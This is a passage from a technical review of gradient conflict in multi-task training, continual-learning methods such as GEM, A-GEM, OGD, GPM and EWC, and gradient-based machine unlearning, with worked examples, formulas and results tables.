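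The ForkMerge paper offers another explanation for harm between tasks, a mismatch between training and test data. It measures this mismatch by how unsure the trained network is about test images. For paintings, a modest amount of auxiliary data reduced the mismatch and improved performance, while a larger amount increased it and hurt performance. For quick drawings, any amount increased the mismatch and hurt performance. The ForkMerge method therefore doesn't use gradient angles. It trains one copy of the network on the target task and another on both tasks, and periodically merges them in whichever proportion scores best on validation data. It averaged 71.1 percent on DomainNet, better than separate networks.

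Entire training runs give a similar answer. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, chose three target tasks from CIFAR-100 and trained each alongside many random sets of other tasks. They measured conflict as a low cosine between the target's gradient and the combined gradient of all the tasks. More conflict went with three properties that earlier work had linked to poor generalisation:

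- higher sharpness, which is how much the loss can rise after a small change to the parameters;
- higher gradient covariance, which is how much the gradients of individual examples differ;
- higher Fisher information early in training, a measure based on the squared length of gradients computed with the model's own predictions as labels.

But conflict had almost no correlation with test accuracy. For telling kinds of fish apart, the set of companion tasks with the lowest cosine gave the best accuracy, despite worse values on all three properties.

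The cosine between the target task's gradient and the combined gradient falls as tasks are added, even if none of them conflict, because the combined gradient includes the target's own. If the gradients were equally long and at right angles to one another, the cosine would be 0.71 for two tasks and 0.22 for 20. The runs used two to 20 tasks, so some of the apparent conflict may only reflect the number of tasks. Larger sets of tasks also bring more data, which could hide any harm conflict does to accuracy.

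A second result from the same paper doesn't depend on that measure. Mueller and colleagues compared joint and separate training at points where the target's training loss was equal. A gap in test accuracy often appeared early, while the loss was still far above its final value. In one experiment, the target was half of a set of clothing images. Adding the other half with correct labels raised test accuracy at a given training loss, and adding it with shuffled labels lowered it. Because the networks being compared had reached the same training loss, poor optimisation of that loss can't explain the difference in accuracy.

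In language models, too, lower gradient conflict can accompany worse performance. In *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022), Mueller, Andrews and Dredze trained versions of T5, an early text-to-text model, on eight language-understanding tasks. Models that received no prompt identifying the task had slightly less conflict late in training than models with prompts, but they performed worse. Without a prompt, the model had to work out the task from the text alone, a difficulty that comparing gradient directions doesn't measure.

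Royer and colleagues found gradient conflict somewhat informative. Throughout training, they measured the share of task pairs whose gradients had a negative cosine. A very high share usually went with a poor model, for instance early in training. Below that level, the share did not track performance, and on CelebA it often rose toward the end of training while the loss kept falling. The learning rate affected the share far more than network size did, yet network size had a large effect on negative transfer. For photographs paired with sketches, a larger network could make training on both tasks beneficial instead of harmful.

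Comparing pairs of tasks was more informative. Quick drawings were an outlier among the DomainNet styles, both in how often their gradients conflicted and in how joint training affected accuracy. Average conflict may therefore help researchers decide which tasks to group together, even if it is a poor guide to whether a particular step needs correcting.

### Why conflict need not mean harm

Some conflicts reflect a real trade-off. For example, with the losses (θ − 10)² and θ², no update rule can lower both when θ is between 0 and 10. The method only determines where θ stops in that range, much as the specialised methods in Xin and colleagues' translation experiments reached different points on one trade-off curve. A fixed weighting of the losses can reach the same point with less computation.

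Other conflicts are temporary. If a network has enough capacity for both tasks, their gradients may oppose each other during training even if it eventually reaches parameters that suit both. Near the end of training, the gradients may also be so small that a negative cosine between them has little effect on either loss. This could explain why conflicts became more common in Royer and colleagues' runs without doing visible damage, although they did not test this. Projecting away a temporary conflict can slow progress on one task without improving the final result for the other.

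In some settings there is little conflict to remove. *PiKE* (2025) is based on the observation that gradients from different data sources rarely conflict in language-model pretraining. The method adjusts how much of each source the model trains on. Sources can differ greatly in how much they help even when their gradients don't conflict.

Conflicting gradients can also come from useful data. An example that contradicts what a model has learned so far may produce a gradient that opposes the others, and the model may need that example. The same may be true of whole tasks. Mueller and colleagues consider it intuitive that joint training needs some conflict between tasks to generalise better than separate training.

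## How accurately can gradient conflict be measured?

Poor measurement could partly explain the weak link between conflict and harm. Training estimates each gradient from a batch of examples, and the noise in these estimates biases the cosine between two gradients toward zero. The cosine also depends on how the network is parameterised. In addition, the optimiser can reintroduce a conflict that a method has removed by projection.

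### Noise pulls the cosine toward zero

A measured gradient is the true gradient plus an error that depends on which examples happened to be in the batch. If the two objectives use separate batches, their errors are independent and average to zero, so the measured inner product is right on average. The measured lengths are too long, however, because the error adds to the squared length whichever way it points. Let N be the error's average squared length divided by the squared length of the true gradient. The measured squared length is then about 1 + N times the true one, which gives

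measured cosine ≈ true cosine / √((1 + N₁)(1 + N₂))

If each gradient estimate contains independent noise with nine times the squared norm of the true gradient, a true cosine of −0.5 will be measured as about −0.05. The small cosines that Yi and colleagues measured in safety fine-tuning could therefore come from gradients that barely conflict or from noisy estimates of gradients that conflict strongly.

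Noise also weakens projection. A reference gradient with N = 9 is mostly error, so projecting an update off it removes, on average, only about 1/(1 + N) of the conflict with the true reference gradient, which leaves about nine-tenths of the first-order harm.

### How noisy are gradients in large models?

The gradient noise scale is the batch size at which N equals 1, and N at any other batch size is the noise scale divided by that size. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the noise scale for more than 400 pretraining and image-model runs, with models of up to 1 billion parameters. By the end of well-tuned language-model runs, it was roughly 500,000 to 1 million tokens, so a batch of 100,000 tokens would have an N of 5 to 10. At a given loss, the noise scale was about the same for small and large models. But it changed nearly tenfold when the learning rate changed by a factor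 of 8 or 16, so a value from one run may not apply to another.

Fine-tuning data are usually narrower than web text. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (Choi and Kim, 2026) compared gradients estimated from 200 and from 1,000 examples in a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. The average cosine between the two estimates was 0.847, where perfect measurement would give 1. By the formula above, that implies a noise scale of about 60 examples if the two samples were separate, or 110 if the larger sample contained the smaller. N would then be a tolerable 0.3 to 0.5 with 200 examples, but 8 to 14 with a batch of eight.

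A rougher measurement gave a similar range. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (2026) estimated the slope of an 8-billion-parameter model's loss along one random direction, on a sentiment-classification task. The noise was as large as the typical slope until the batch reached 128 to 256 examples.

N also grows when the true gradient is small. In *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks*, Ibrahim (2026) trained simulated electrical circuits on pairs of tasks and found that the cosine varied more where one task's gradient could be small. A model that already reliably refuses harmful requests probably has a small safety gradient. If so, conflict is hardest to measure at the start of fine-tuning, before any damage has occurred.

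### How often is the sign wrong?

The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. With a billion parameters, that is about 0.00003, so a measured cosine of −0.05 looks like overwhelming evidence of conflict. Hattler, Liu and Thuerey (2026) point out in *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* that random gradients are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions, whereas real conflicts persisted in the networks they trained to solve physics equations.

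The 1/√d rule assumes that the errors in different parameters are independent and equally large. In practice one unusual example shifts many parameters together, which concentrates the noise in fewer directions. The spread then depends on an effective dimension,

d_eff = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the error and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the noise is spread evenly over k directions and absent from the rest, d_eff is k, however many parameters the network has. The table applies this to a true cosine of −0.5 with N = 9 for both gradients, assuming roughly normal errors and true gradients that lie within the noisy directions.

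| Effective dimension | Average reading | Spread | Chance of a wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 31% |
| 1,000 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 6% |
| 10,000 | −0.05 | 0.01 | less than one in a million |

A method that acts only on the sign may be very reliable or little better than chance, and the parameter count alone isn't enough to tell which.

The calculation also needs a separate batch for each loss. When both losses use the same examples, the errors in their gradient estimates are correlated, and the average inner product becomes g₁·g₂ + tr(C)/B, where B is the batch size and C is the covariance between the two losses' gradients on a single example. The extra term can make unrelated objectives look aligned or opposed.

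### Do the two objectives need to share examples?

In *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, Zhang and Cheng (2026) argue that gradients reveal how two tasks are related only if the tasks share training examples. They trained a network with about 500,000 parameters to predict several properties of molecules, such as different kinds of toxicity. Every ten steps they recorded the cosine between each pair of tasks' gradients, and averaged the readings over the last fifth of training. They then checked whether the measured properties were correlated in pairs with high cosines.

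The researchers varied the overlap between tasks by randomly splitting the molecules so that the tasks had fewer in common. Overlap is the number of molecules measured for both tasks divided by the number measured for at least one.

| Overlap | Correlation between gradient cosines and measured task relations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.79 | < 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 50% | 0.70 | < 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 40% | 0.53 | < 10⁻⁵ |
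| 30% | 0.25 | 0.044 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 0.076 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.274 |

A curve fitted to the results had its midpoint at 29.7 percent overlap, and Zhang and Cheng recommend at least 40 percent. In standard molecular benchmarks, the median overlap across 210 pairs of datasets was only 7.8 percent.

The exact threshold is doubtful. The measured task relations come from the shared molecules, so they become unreliable at low overlap too. Zhang and Cheng attribute about half of the decline to this. A separate set of 21 enzyme tasks gave a correlation of 0.67 even though the average overlap was only about 20 percent, which Zhang and Cheng attribute to the pairs that overlapped more. It is also unclear which data the experiment used. The dataset named in the text has 351 task pairs, but the results cover at most 66.

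Two large samples from the same population give accurate estimates of both gradients even if they share no examples, so their theoretical claim that gradients from disjoint samples carry no information about how tasks are related is too strong. The shared-batch term, tr(C)/B, could also explain the decline. It is larger in small batches, and theirs held only 32 molecules. When two tasks share molecules, the term partly reflects how the two properties vary together, which is what they compared the cosines with, and it shrinks as the overlap falls.

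This matters for safety fine-tuning, where the user's data usually has nothing in common with the safety examples. The first-order rule still holds there, even if the inner product is a poor measure of how the two tasks are related in general.

*Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (Kang, 2025) uses electrical resistivity data for 52,388 alloys and hardness data for 800, with little overlap between the two sets. The task gradients were 66 to 75 degrees apart (cosines of about 0.26 to 0.41), so they did not conflict. Yet joint training lowered the share of variance explained from 0.90 to 0.84 for resistivity and from 0.83 to 0.69 for hardness. Kang attributes the drops to mismatched tasks and the 65-to-1 imbalance in the data.

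### The same network can give different cosines

Even without noise, the cosine between two objectives' gradients depends partly on how the model's weights are scaled. In an attention head, the query and key projection matrices affect the output only through their product. Doubling one and halving the other leaves every output unchanged, but it halves the first matrix's gradient and doubles the second's. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) used such rescalings to make two versions of a sentiment classifier with identical predictions, then removed the 22 heads that a gradient-based ranking selected in each. The rankings disagreed on four heads, and the pruned versions scored 94.84 and 50.92 percent.

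Kim studied the size of gradients, but rescaling can also reverse the sign of a conflict. Suppose the inner product of two losses' gradients gets +1 from one matrix and −2 from another, for a total of −1. If a rescaling doubles both losses' gradients for the first matrix and halves them for the second, the total becomes 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, and the conflict is gone. Each sign is correct for its own scaling, because gradient descent takes a different step under each. But a ranking of heads by conflict, like the one Cai and colleagues compute from calibration data, depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

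LoRA changes the parameters more drastically by writing a layer's weights as W₀ + sBA, where W₀ is frozen, s is a constant, and A and B are the small trainable matrices. *SDS-LoRA* (2026) gives the gradients for A and B as sBᵀG and sGAᵀ, where G is the gradient for the full weights. A conflict test on LoRA parameters therefore compares filtered versions of the full gradients.

For example, take a layer with two inputs and one output, with full gradients (1, 1) and (1, −2). Their inner product is −1, so the objectives conflict. If A is (1, 0), both gradients for B equal s, and the objectives agree. This is correct for a LoRA step, which can change only the first weight at this point, but wrong for full fine-tuning. Training normally starts with B at zero, which makes the gradient for A zero. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting*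 (2026) warns that scores computed at this stage give every parameter in A an importance of zero, whatever its later role.

### Adam can undo a projection

Projection usually acts on the gradient, but the optimiser can change the gradient's direction before updating the weights. Adam keeps a running average of the gradient (momentum) and divides each entry by the square root of a running average of that entry's squared gradients. Suppose the protected gradient is (1, 1) and the projected gradient is (1, −1), so their inner product is zero. If Adam rescales the two entries by 0.1 and 1, the step becomes (0.1, −1). Its inner product with the protected gradient is −0.9, so at a small learning rate η the protected loss rises by about 0.9η.

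Without momentum, the right test for gradient conflict under Adam is an inner product that weights each parameter's term by Adam's scale for that parameter. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) uses this form to analyse how training on one example affects another.

Momentum alone can reintroduce conflict, because most of each step comes from earlier gradients. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) measured both effects in networks trained to solve physics equations. It used a method whose direction never conflicts with any task, then checked whether the optimiser's actual step did. Plain gradient descent never reintroduced conflict. Adam did so in 12.8 to 64.6 percent of steps, depending on the problem, and gradient descent with momentum did so in 51.3 to 86.3 percent.

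Another failure affects methods that remove only a fraction α of the gradient along protected directions. With α = 0.5, the gradient there halves, but in time Adam's divisor also halves, which restores the step to about its original size. The cancellation is exact only for a direction that lies along a single parameter. Still, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, found that the predicted growth in the effective learning rate, 1/(1 − α), matched measurements within 8 percent. They trained a 256-million-parameter language model on eight text domains in turn. Their forgetting score was 12.6 with no protection, 11.0 with ordinary projection and 9.1 when Adam's divisor used the original gradient instead. In a harder test with more overlap between the domains, changing the divisor this way did worse than no protection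 unless α also adapted to the overlap.

### Remedies and their costs

Larger batches are the simplest way to reduce noise. Cutting N from 9 to 1 takes nine times as many examples. If N falls to 1 for both gradients, a true cosine of −0.5 is measured as −0.25. Enlarging only the reference batch gives −0.11. A method that recomputes the reference gradient at every step has to process the extra examples each time. Choi and Kim avoid this by measuring conflict once, before training, and they saw diminishing returns beyond 200 examples per dataset. But a single measurement can't detect whether conflicts appear or disappear later.

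Averaging the gradients over steps, rather than the cosines, also helps because a running average of the reference gradient reduces N. Averaging 100 independent cosine readings makes the spread ten times smaller but leaves the average at −0.05. The running average takes 16 gigabytes to store for a model with 8 billion parameters, and it becomes outdated as the parameters change.

One can also estimate N and correct the cosine for it by comparing gradient lengths at two batch sizes. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) did this for language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, using batches of 1 and 64 and averaging over 4,096 batches. When training runs on several processors, the measurement adds almost no computation, since each processor already computes a small-batch gradient before the gradients are combined. The correction restores the cosine's size on average, but it can't fix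 a wrong sign.

With Adam, the remedy is to project the final step. In the example, projecting (0.1, −1) off (1, 1) gives (0.55, −0.55), which leaves the protected loss unchanged to first order. The trainer has to keep the reference gradient until Adam has computed the step. The projection also overrides some of Adam's scaling, so the first parameter moves 5.5 times as far as it would have without projection.

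Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, compared the options on a 0.5-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned it for 60 steps on eight examples while protecting the dominant directions of each weight matrix, so their projection did not depend on a noisy reference gradient.

| What they projected | Share of weight change in protected directions | Rise in loss on other text |
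|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 13.0 |
| The gradient | 69% | 0.72 |
| The final step | 0% | 0.13 |
| Both | 0% | 3.28 |

Projecting both and projecting only the final step kept the weights out of the protected directions equally well, but projecting both did far more damage. Keeping the weights out of those directions was therefore not enough to prevent harm.

With several tasks, the final step has to avoid conflict with all of them. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* finds the nearest such step by solving a small optimisation problem. This lowered the error in every physics setting tested, but the extra training time grew with the number of tasks. Hattler and colleagues use a rule that needs less computation and takes three lines of code. It zeroes every entry of Adam's step whose sign differs from that of the conflict-free direction and enlarges the rest to compensate, but it doesn't guarantee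 that the resulting step avoids conflict with every task. On one fluid equation, it cut the mean squared error from 0.00084 to 0.00058.

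## How does continual learning use old gradients to prevent forgetting?

In continual learning, most of the data from earlier tasks is no longer available when a new task arrives. Ordinary training then follows only the new task's gradient, so performance on the old tasks can collapse, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training on all the tasks together avoids this, but Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) argue in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that storing and replaying enough old data becomes impractical as tasks accumulate.

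The protection is one-sided because the network has already learned the old tasks. Their losses only need to stay low, while the new task's loss still needs to fall a lot. Too much protection also limits what the network can learn. Freezing the weights, for example, prevents all forgetting but also stops the network from learning anything new.

### One constraint for each old task

At each step on a new task t, Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), the method of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, computes the new gradient g and a gradient g_k on its stored examples from each earlier task k. If g conflicts with any of them, GEM replaces it with the nearest vector z that conflicts with none:

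minimise ½‖g − z‖², subject to z·g_k ≥ 0 for every k < t

This is a quadratic programme, meaning a quadratic function to minimise under linear constraints. It has one variable per network parameter, or 1.1 million in the CIFAR-100 experiment. However, the solution always has the form z = g + v₁g₁ + … + v_{t−1}g_{t−1}, with no negative weights, so it is enough to find the weights that make this sum shortest. This equivalent problem, called the dual, has one variable per old task, so at most 19 in a sequence of 20 tasks. The most time-consuming part is then computing a separate gradient for every old task at every step.

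Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM on MNIST Rotations, a sequence of 20 tasks in which the network classifies handwritten digits rotated by a different angle in each task. Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on a task from when the network finishes learning it to the end of the sequence, so forgetting makes it negative.

| Training | Accuracy, 1 epoch per task | Backward transfer | Accuracy, 5 epochs per task | Backward transfer |
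|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, one task after another | 0.53 | −0.08 | 0.43 | −0.40 |
| GEM | 0.86 | +0.05 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| All tasks shuffled together | 0.83 | – | 0.89 | – |

GEM matched joint training, and after a single pass through each task's data, training on later tasks had even improved accuracy on earlier ones. But the store held 5,120 examples, about a quarter of all the training data. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 0.654 with a store of that size to 0.487 with 200 examples.

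Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also added a constant, 0.5 in these runs, to every weight v_k, so each corrected step includes some of every old task's gradient, even for tasks that did not conflict with the new one. This amounts to some extra training on the stored examples, so the gain on old tasks doesn't come from removing conflict alone.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction*, found that this constant raised average accuracy by 1.55 points on MNIST Rotations. They attribute the gain to a margin for error. GEM constrains only the loss on the stored examples, which can stay level while the loss on the rest of the old task rises. Requiring z·g_k to be clearly positive, instead of just non-negative, allows for that error but slows progress on the new task. They got a better trade-off by splitting each constraint into several, one for each part of the network or each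 part of the stored examples.

### One averaged constraint

A-GEM, from Chaudhry and colleagues, replaces the separate constraints with a single constraint on the average loss over old tasks. It computes one reference gradient from a random batch of stored examples and applies the one-sided projection formula.

In the worked example, let (4, 0) be the new task's gradient and (−1, 1) the gradient of old task A, and add an old task B with gradient (3, −1). The average old gradient is (1, 0), which has a positive dot product with the new gradient, so A-GEM leaves the new gradient unchanged. Task A's loss rises by 4η, and task B's falls by 12η. GEM replaces the new gradient with (2, 2), which leaves A's loss unchanged and lowers B's by 4η, but makes only half as much progress on the new task.

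Chaudhry and colleagues compared the two methods on 17 tasks, with one pass through the data. Permuted MNIST scrambles the pixels of the digits differently for each task, and Split CIFAR divides CIFAR-100 into groups of five classes.

| Method | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR | Training time, CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 47.9% | 42.9% | 105 s |
| GEM | 89.5% | 61.2% | 5,238 s |
| A-GEM | 89.1% | 62.3% | 449 s |
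| Joint training | 95.3% | 68.3% | – |

A-GEM was about as accurate as GEM and 12 times as fast, partly because it had fewer steps to correct. As tasks accumulated, GEM found a conflict with at least one earlier task at almost every step.

GEM should limit the worst accuracy loss on any old task better than A-GEM, and it did on the stored CIFAR images, where the largest drop was 0.05 with GEM and 0.15 with A-GEM. On test images, which were not stored, the largest drops were 0.14 and 0.15, so GEM had almost no advantage.

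Both methods keep the new gradient's weight at 1 and adjust only the weight on the old ones. *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses the losses to set the balance. One of its schemes weights the old gradient by the ratio of the old loss to the new loss, without checking for conflict, and trains only on stored examples once the new loss is small. Another rotates the new gradient toward the old one by an angle that depends on both losses, whether or not the two gradients conflict. The rotating version reached 91.2 percent on Permuted MNIST and 66.1 percent on Split CIFAR, better than A-GEM on both. The sign of the inner product apparently omits useful information about how badly each task is doing.

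### Protecting outputs instead of losses

Once a network has learned a task, the loss gradient is a poor guide to what the network must preserve. By the chain rule, an example's loss gradient is the gradient of the network's outputs multiplied by the error in its prediction. With two classes and 99 percent confidence in the right answer, the error is 0.01, so the loss gradient is a hundredth of the corresponding output gradient. At a minimum of the old loss, the average loss gradient is zero, so its inner product with every update is also zero. A conflict test then finds no conflict, even though a large enough step can still raise the old loss through curvature. GEM and A-GEM recompute the old gradient at each step, so they can react once some damage has occurred.

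Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, therefore store output gradients. After each task, Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD) takes a sample of examples, 200 in their tests, and computes the gradient of the network's raw score for the correct class. It turns these gradients into a set of mutually orthogonal directions v_i and removes all of them from every later update:

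g̃ = g − Σ_i (g·v_i / v_i·v_i) v_i

A step along g̃ leaves the stored outputs unchanged to first order. The table gives average accuracy over five tasks, calculated from the scores Farajtabar and colleagues report for each. In Split MNIST, each task is to tell two digits apart.

| Method | Split MNIST | Permuted MNIST | Rotated MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 94.3% | 79.6% | 83.4% |
| A-GEM | 93.5% | 89.4% | 87.3% |
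| OGD | 98.8% | 88.4% | 88.3% |

OGD's clear win is on Split MNIST, where A-GEM did slightly worse than training with no protection against forgetting. This fits the argument about vanishing gradients, because telling two digits apart is so easy that the network fits nearly every example, leaving A-GEM with a tiny, noisy reference gradient.

OGD measures the output gradients only once, at the end of each task, so they go out of date as the parameters move. Abbana Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, proved that OGD resists forgetting in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealised limit of very wide networks in which these gradients stay fixed during training. Real networks depart from that limit, and Farajtabar and colleagues found that large learning rates made OGD worse. They also report that every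 method they tried failed badly on very dissimilar tasks, such as digits rotated by more than 90 degrees.

Storage is another obstacle. Each gradient for a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes, so storing 200 gradients per task takes 3.2 terabytes. *FOGO* (2026) calls both the storage and the projection prohibitive for large models.

### Storing the inputs to each layer

Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, found a far more compact description of what to protect. For a layer with weight matrix W and input x, one example's gradient is δxᵀ, where δ is the error at the layer's output. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of x, so the inputs determine which directions the gradients can take. Moreover, if a weight change ΔW satisfies ΔWx = 0, the layer's output for x stays exactly the same, however large the change. Gradient Projection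 Memory (GPM) uses this as follows:

1. After learning a task, run a sample of its examples through the network and record the inputs to each layer.
2. Use singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much of the data lies along them, to find the few directions that account for most of the inputs, such as 99 percent of their total squared length.
3. Add any new directions to a matrix M for that layer, as columns of length 1 at right angles to one another.
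4. On later tasks, replace each layer's gradient G by G − GMMᵀ.

GPM reached 93.9 percent accuracy on ten Permuted MNIST tasks, compared with 83.6 for A-GEM and 82.6 for OGD, and used about 400 times less memory than OGD. On ten CIFAR-100 tasks, it scored 72.5 percent with no measurable forgetting, compared with 64.0 for A-GEM. Simple replay, which mixes stored examples into the training batches, came close at 71.7 percent. GPM's more practical advantage over replay is that it keeps no raw data, which matters when old examples are private.

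### Running out of free directions

An inequality constraint such as GEM's rules out the half of all directions that would raise an old loss. A strict constraint such as OGD's or GPM's also rules out the half that would lower it, leaving only directions perpendicular to the old gradient. Strict methods therefore can't deliberately improve an old task, and each independent direction they store permanently removes one dimension from the updates they allow. In the two-parameter example, a strict method that stored the gradients of both old tasks would have no direction left for an update.

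| Constraint | Step | New task | Old task A | Old task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or A-GEM | (4, 0) | −16η | +4η | −12η |
| GEM | (2, 2) | −8η | 0 | −4η |
| Strict orthogonality | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No non-zero vector in the plane is at right angles to both old gradients, so learning stops. GEM can still update the weights because it allows a step that helps task B.

Large networks have many more dimensions, but the inputs to a layer can fill them quickly. Saha and colleagues trained a network on five unrelated image datasets in turn, and by the end GPM had blocked 78 percent of the gradient space. At that pace, a seventh dataset would use up the rest, and the network could then learn nothing new. Related tasks fill the space more slowly because they share directions. Twenty tasks from a single image collection used 76 percent.

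Lowering the threshold in step 2 frees more directions but lets later training disturb the old tasks. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) instead allows smaller steps along the stored directions, with the reduction depending on how important each direction was to earlier tasks.

### Elastic Weight Consolidation

Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC), the method of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, never compares gradients. It adds a penalty to the new task's loss L_B for moving away from θ*, the parameters at the end of the old task:

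L_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here λ sets how much the old task matters, and F_i is parameter i's entry in the Fisher information, which estimates how sensitive the network's predictions are to that parameter. Near a minimum of the old loss, F_i approximates the loss's second derivative with respect to parameter i. EWC therefore uses curvature, which remains when the loss gradient has vanished.

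In Kirkpatrick and colleagues' tests on scrambled digits, an equal penalty on every weight kept the network from learning the new task properly, while EWC let it learn the new task and remember the old ones. They also trained an agent on ten Atari games, capping its score on each game at 1, the human level. The agent's total score stayed below 1 with plain training, but with EWC the agent learned to play several of the games, helped by a few parameters specific to each game.

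EWC does much worse when the network sees each example only once. It scored 68.3 percent on Permuted MNIST in Chaudhry and colleagues' comparison, about 21 points below A-GEM, and did no better than plain training on Split CIFAR. They attribute this partly to estimating sensitivity before the network has converged. They also found that EWC needed a large network and several passes through the data.

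EWC is also limited because it scores each parameter separately. Suppose the old loss is (θ₁ − θ₂)². The second derivative with respect to each parameter is 2, so EWC penalises any change to either one, even though increasing both by the same amount would leave the loss unchanged. A projection method that stores the direction (1, −1) would allow that step.

### Continual learning in language models

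For a language model, the most important old task is usually pretraining, but people who fine-tune the model rarely have the pretraining data needed to compute the old gradients. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) estimates these gradients and removes the part of each new update that lies along them.

Many methods save memory by working only on LoRA's small matrices. *Beyond Retention* (2026) removes the part of the LoRA gradients that lies along directions stored from earlier tasks, then passes the result to an optimiser such as AdamW, a variant of Adam. Because the optimiser acts after the projection, it could move the weights back into the protected directions, as Chavan and colleagues measured with Adam.

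O-LoRA gives each task its own pair of matrices, so task t changes the weights by B_tA_t. *CoDe-LoRA* (2026) describes O-LoRA's penalty as pushing A_iA_tᵀ toward zero for every earlier task i. The new update then responds to different input directions from the earlier updates. This condition is weaker than GPM's, because an old task's inputs can also have components outside the directions its own update used.

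*Beyond Endpoint Scores* (2026) tested O-LoRA on 24 monthly batches of new facts. Its retention score averaged 0.644 over time, slightly below the 0.657 of ordinary LoRA training with no protection. The overlap between each new update and the earlier ones grew almost linearly, from 0.0020 in month 2 to 0.0476 in month 23. This growth is consistent with free directions becoming scarce, although according to the paper, the training settings could also have affected the results.

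Other results suggest that language models have room for more tasks. *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) restricts updates to directions that the protected abilities barely use. After a 3-billion-parameter model had learned eight commonsense tasks and tool use, 23 to 33 percent of the directions were still free, depending on the layer type. The paper takes this as evidence that capacity isn't exhausted, but at least two-thirds of the directions were already taken.

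*Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) treats the free space as the directions in which the weights currently have the least energy, rather than as a fixed capacity that gets used up. It found that updates in these directions caused less forgetting than updates in random or heavily used ones. A method that always picks the least-used directions can't run out of them, but those directions still hold some energy, so the method gives up the exact guarantee that strict projection aims for.

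Methods that do not compare gradients remain competitive. *SLE-FNO* (Elhadidy, D'Souza and Arzani, 2026) compared GEM, OGD and EWC with several alternatives on a network that predicts blood flow. Replay and methods that add or reserve parameters for each task retained the most. For language models, the choice of training signal may also matter. The survey *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) describes a comparison in which reinforcement learning preserved earlier knowledge without special protection, while supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of task sequence caused catastrophic forgetting.

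## How does unlearning use gradients to remove some knowledge and keep the rest?

Machine unlearning changes a trained network to remove the influence of one set of data, the forget set, while preserving its performance on another, the retain set. The field grew out of data-protection rules such as the "right to be forgotten", and researchers now also use unlearning to remove copyrighted text or hazardous knowledge from language models.

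Unlearning methods are usually compared with a network retrained from scratch without the forget set. Retraining takes too much computation for large models and is slow even for small ones. In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) needed 43 minutes to retrain an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and less than three minutes to apply their unlearning method.

An unlearned network should match the retrained network, whose accuracy on the forget set depends on what the set contains. The retrained network gets none of the forget set right if the set is a whole class, because it never learned the label. If the set is a random tenth of the photographs, the retrained network still classifies about 95 percent of them correctly, because it learned from similar ones. An unlearned network that scored far below 95 percent would have forgotten too much. Researchers therefore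 compare the two networks' accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and new test images. They also run a membership inference attack, which guesses from a network's outputs whether an example was in its training data. The average gap is the mean difference from the retrained network on these four measures, in percentage points.

### Which sign means conflict?

Let f be the gradient of the ordinary loss on the forget set and r the gradient of the loss on the retain set. Gradient ascent forgets by taking a step of size η along f, which changes the retain loss by about η f·r. Forgetting therefore harms retention when f·r is positive, which means that r conflicts with −f, the gradient of the forgetting objective.

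Papers differ on which sign of the cosine indicates conflict. *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining* (Patel and Qiu, 2025) compares −f with r, so a positive cosine means that forgetting and retaining agree. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (Cai, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares f with r and calls their cosine the coupling, so a positive value means that forgetting and retaining conflict.

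For example, let the forget gradient be f = (1, 1) and the retain gradient be r = (1, 0). A step of size η along f raises the forget loss by 2η and the retain loss by η. Projecting f off r leaves (0, 1). A step along that direction leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order, but raises the forget loss by only η. If f and r were parallel, projection would remove all of f and leave no update.

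### Choosing weights by the size of the forget gradient

SalUn, Fan and colleagues' method, computes f once, before unlearning starts, and freezes the half of the weights whose entries in f are smallest in absolute value. It then trains the other half on the forget set with random wrong labels and on the retain set with the correct ones. When the forget set was a random tenth of CIFAR-10, the average gap was 1.15 points, compared with 7.15 for random relabelling without freezing any weights. When the forget set was half the data, the gaps were 2.65 and 6.65.

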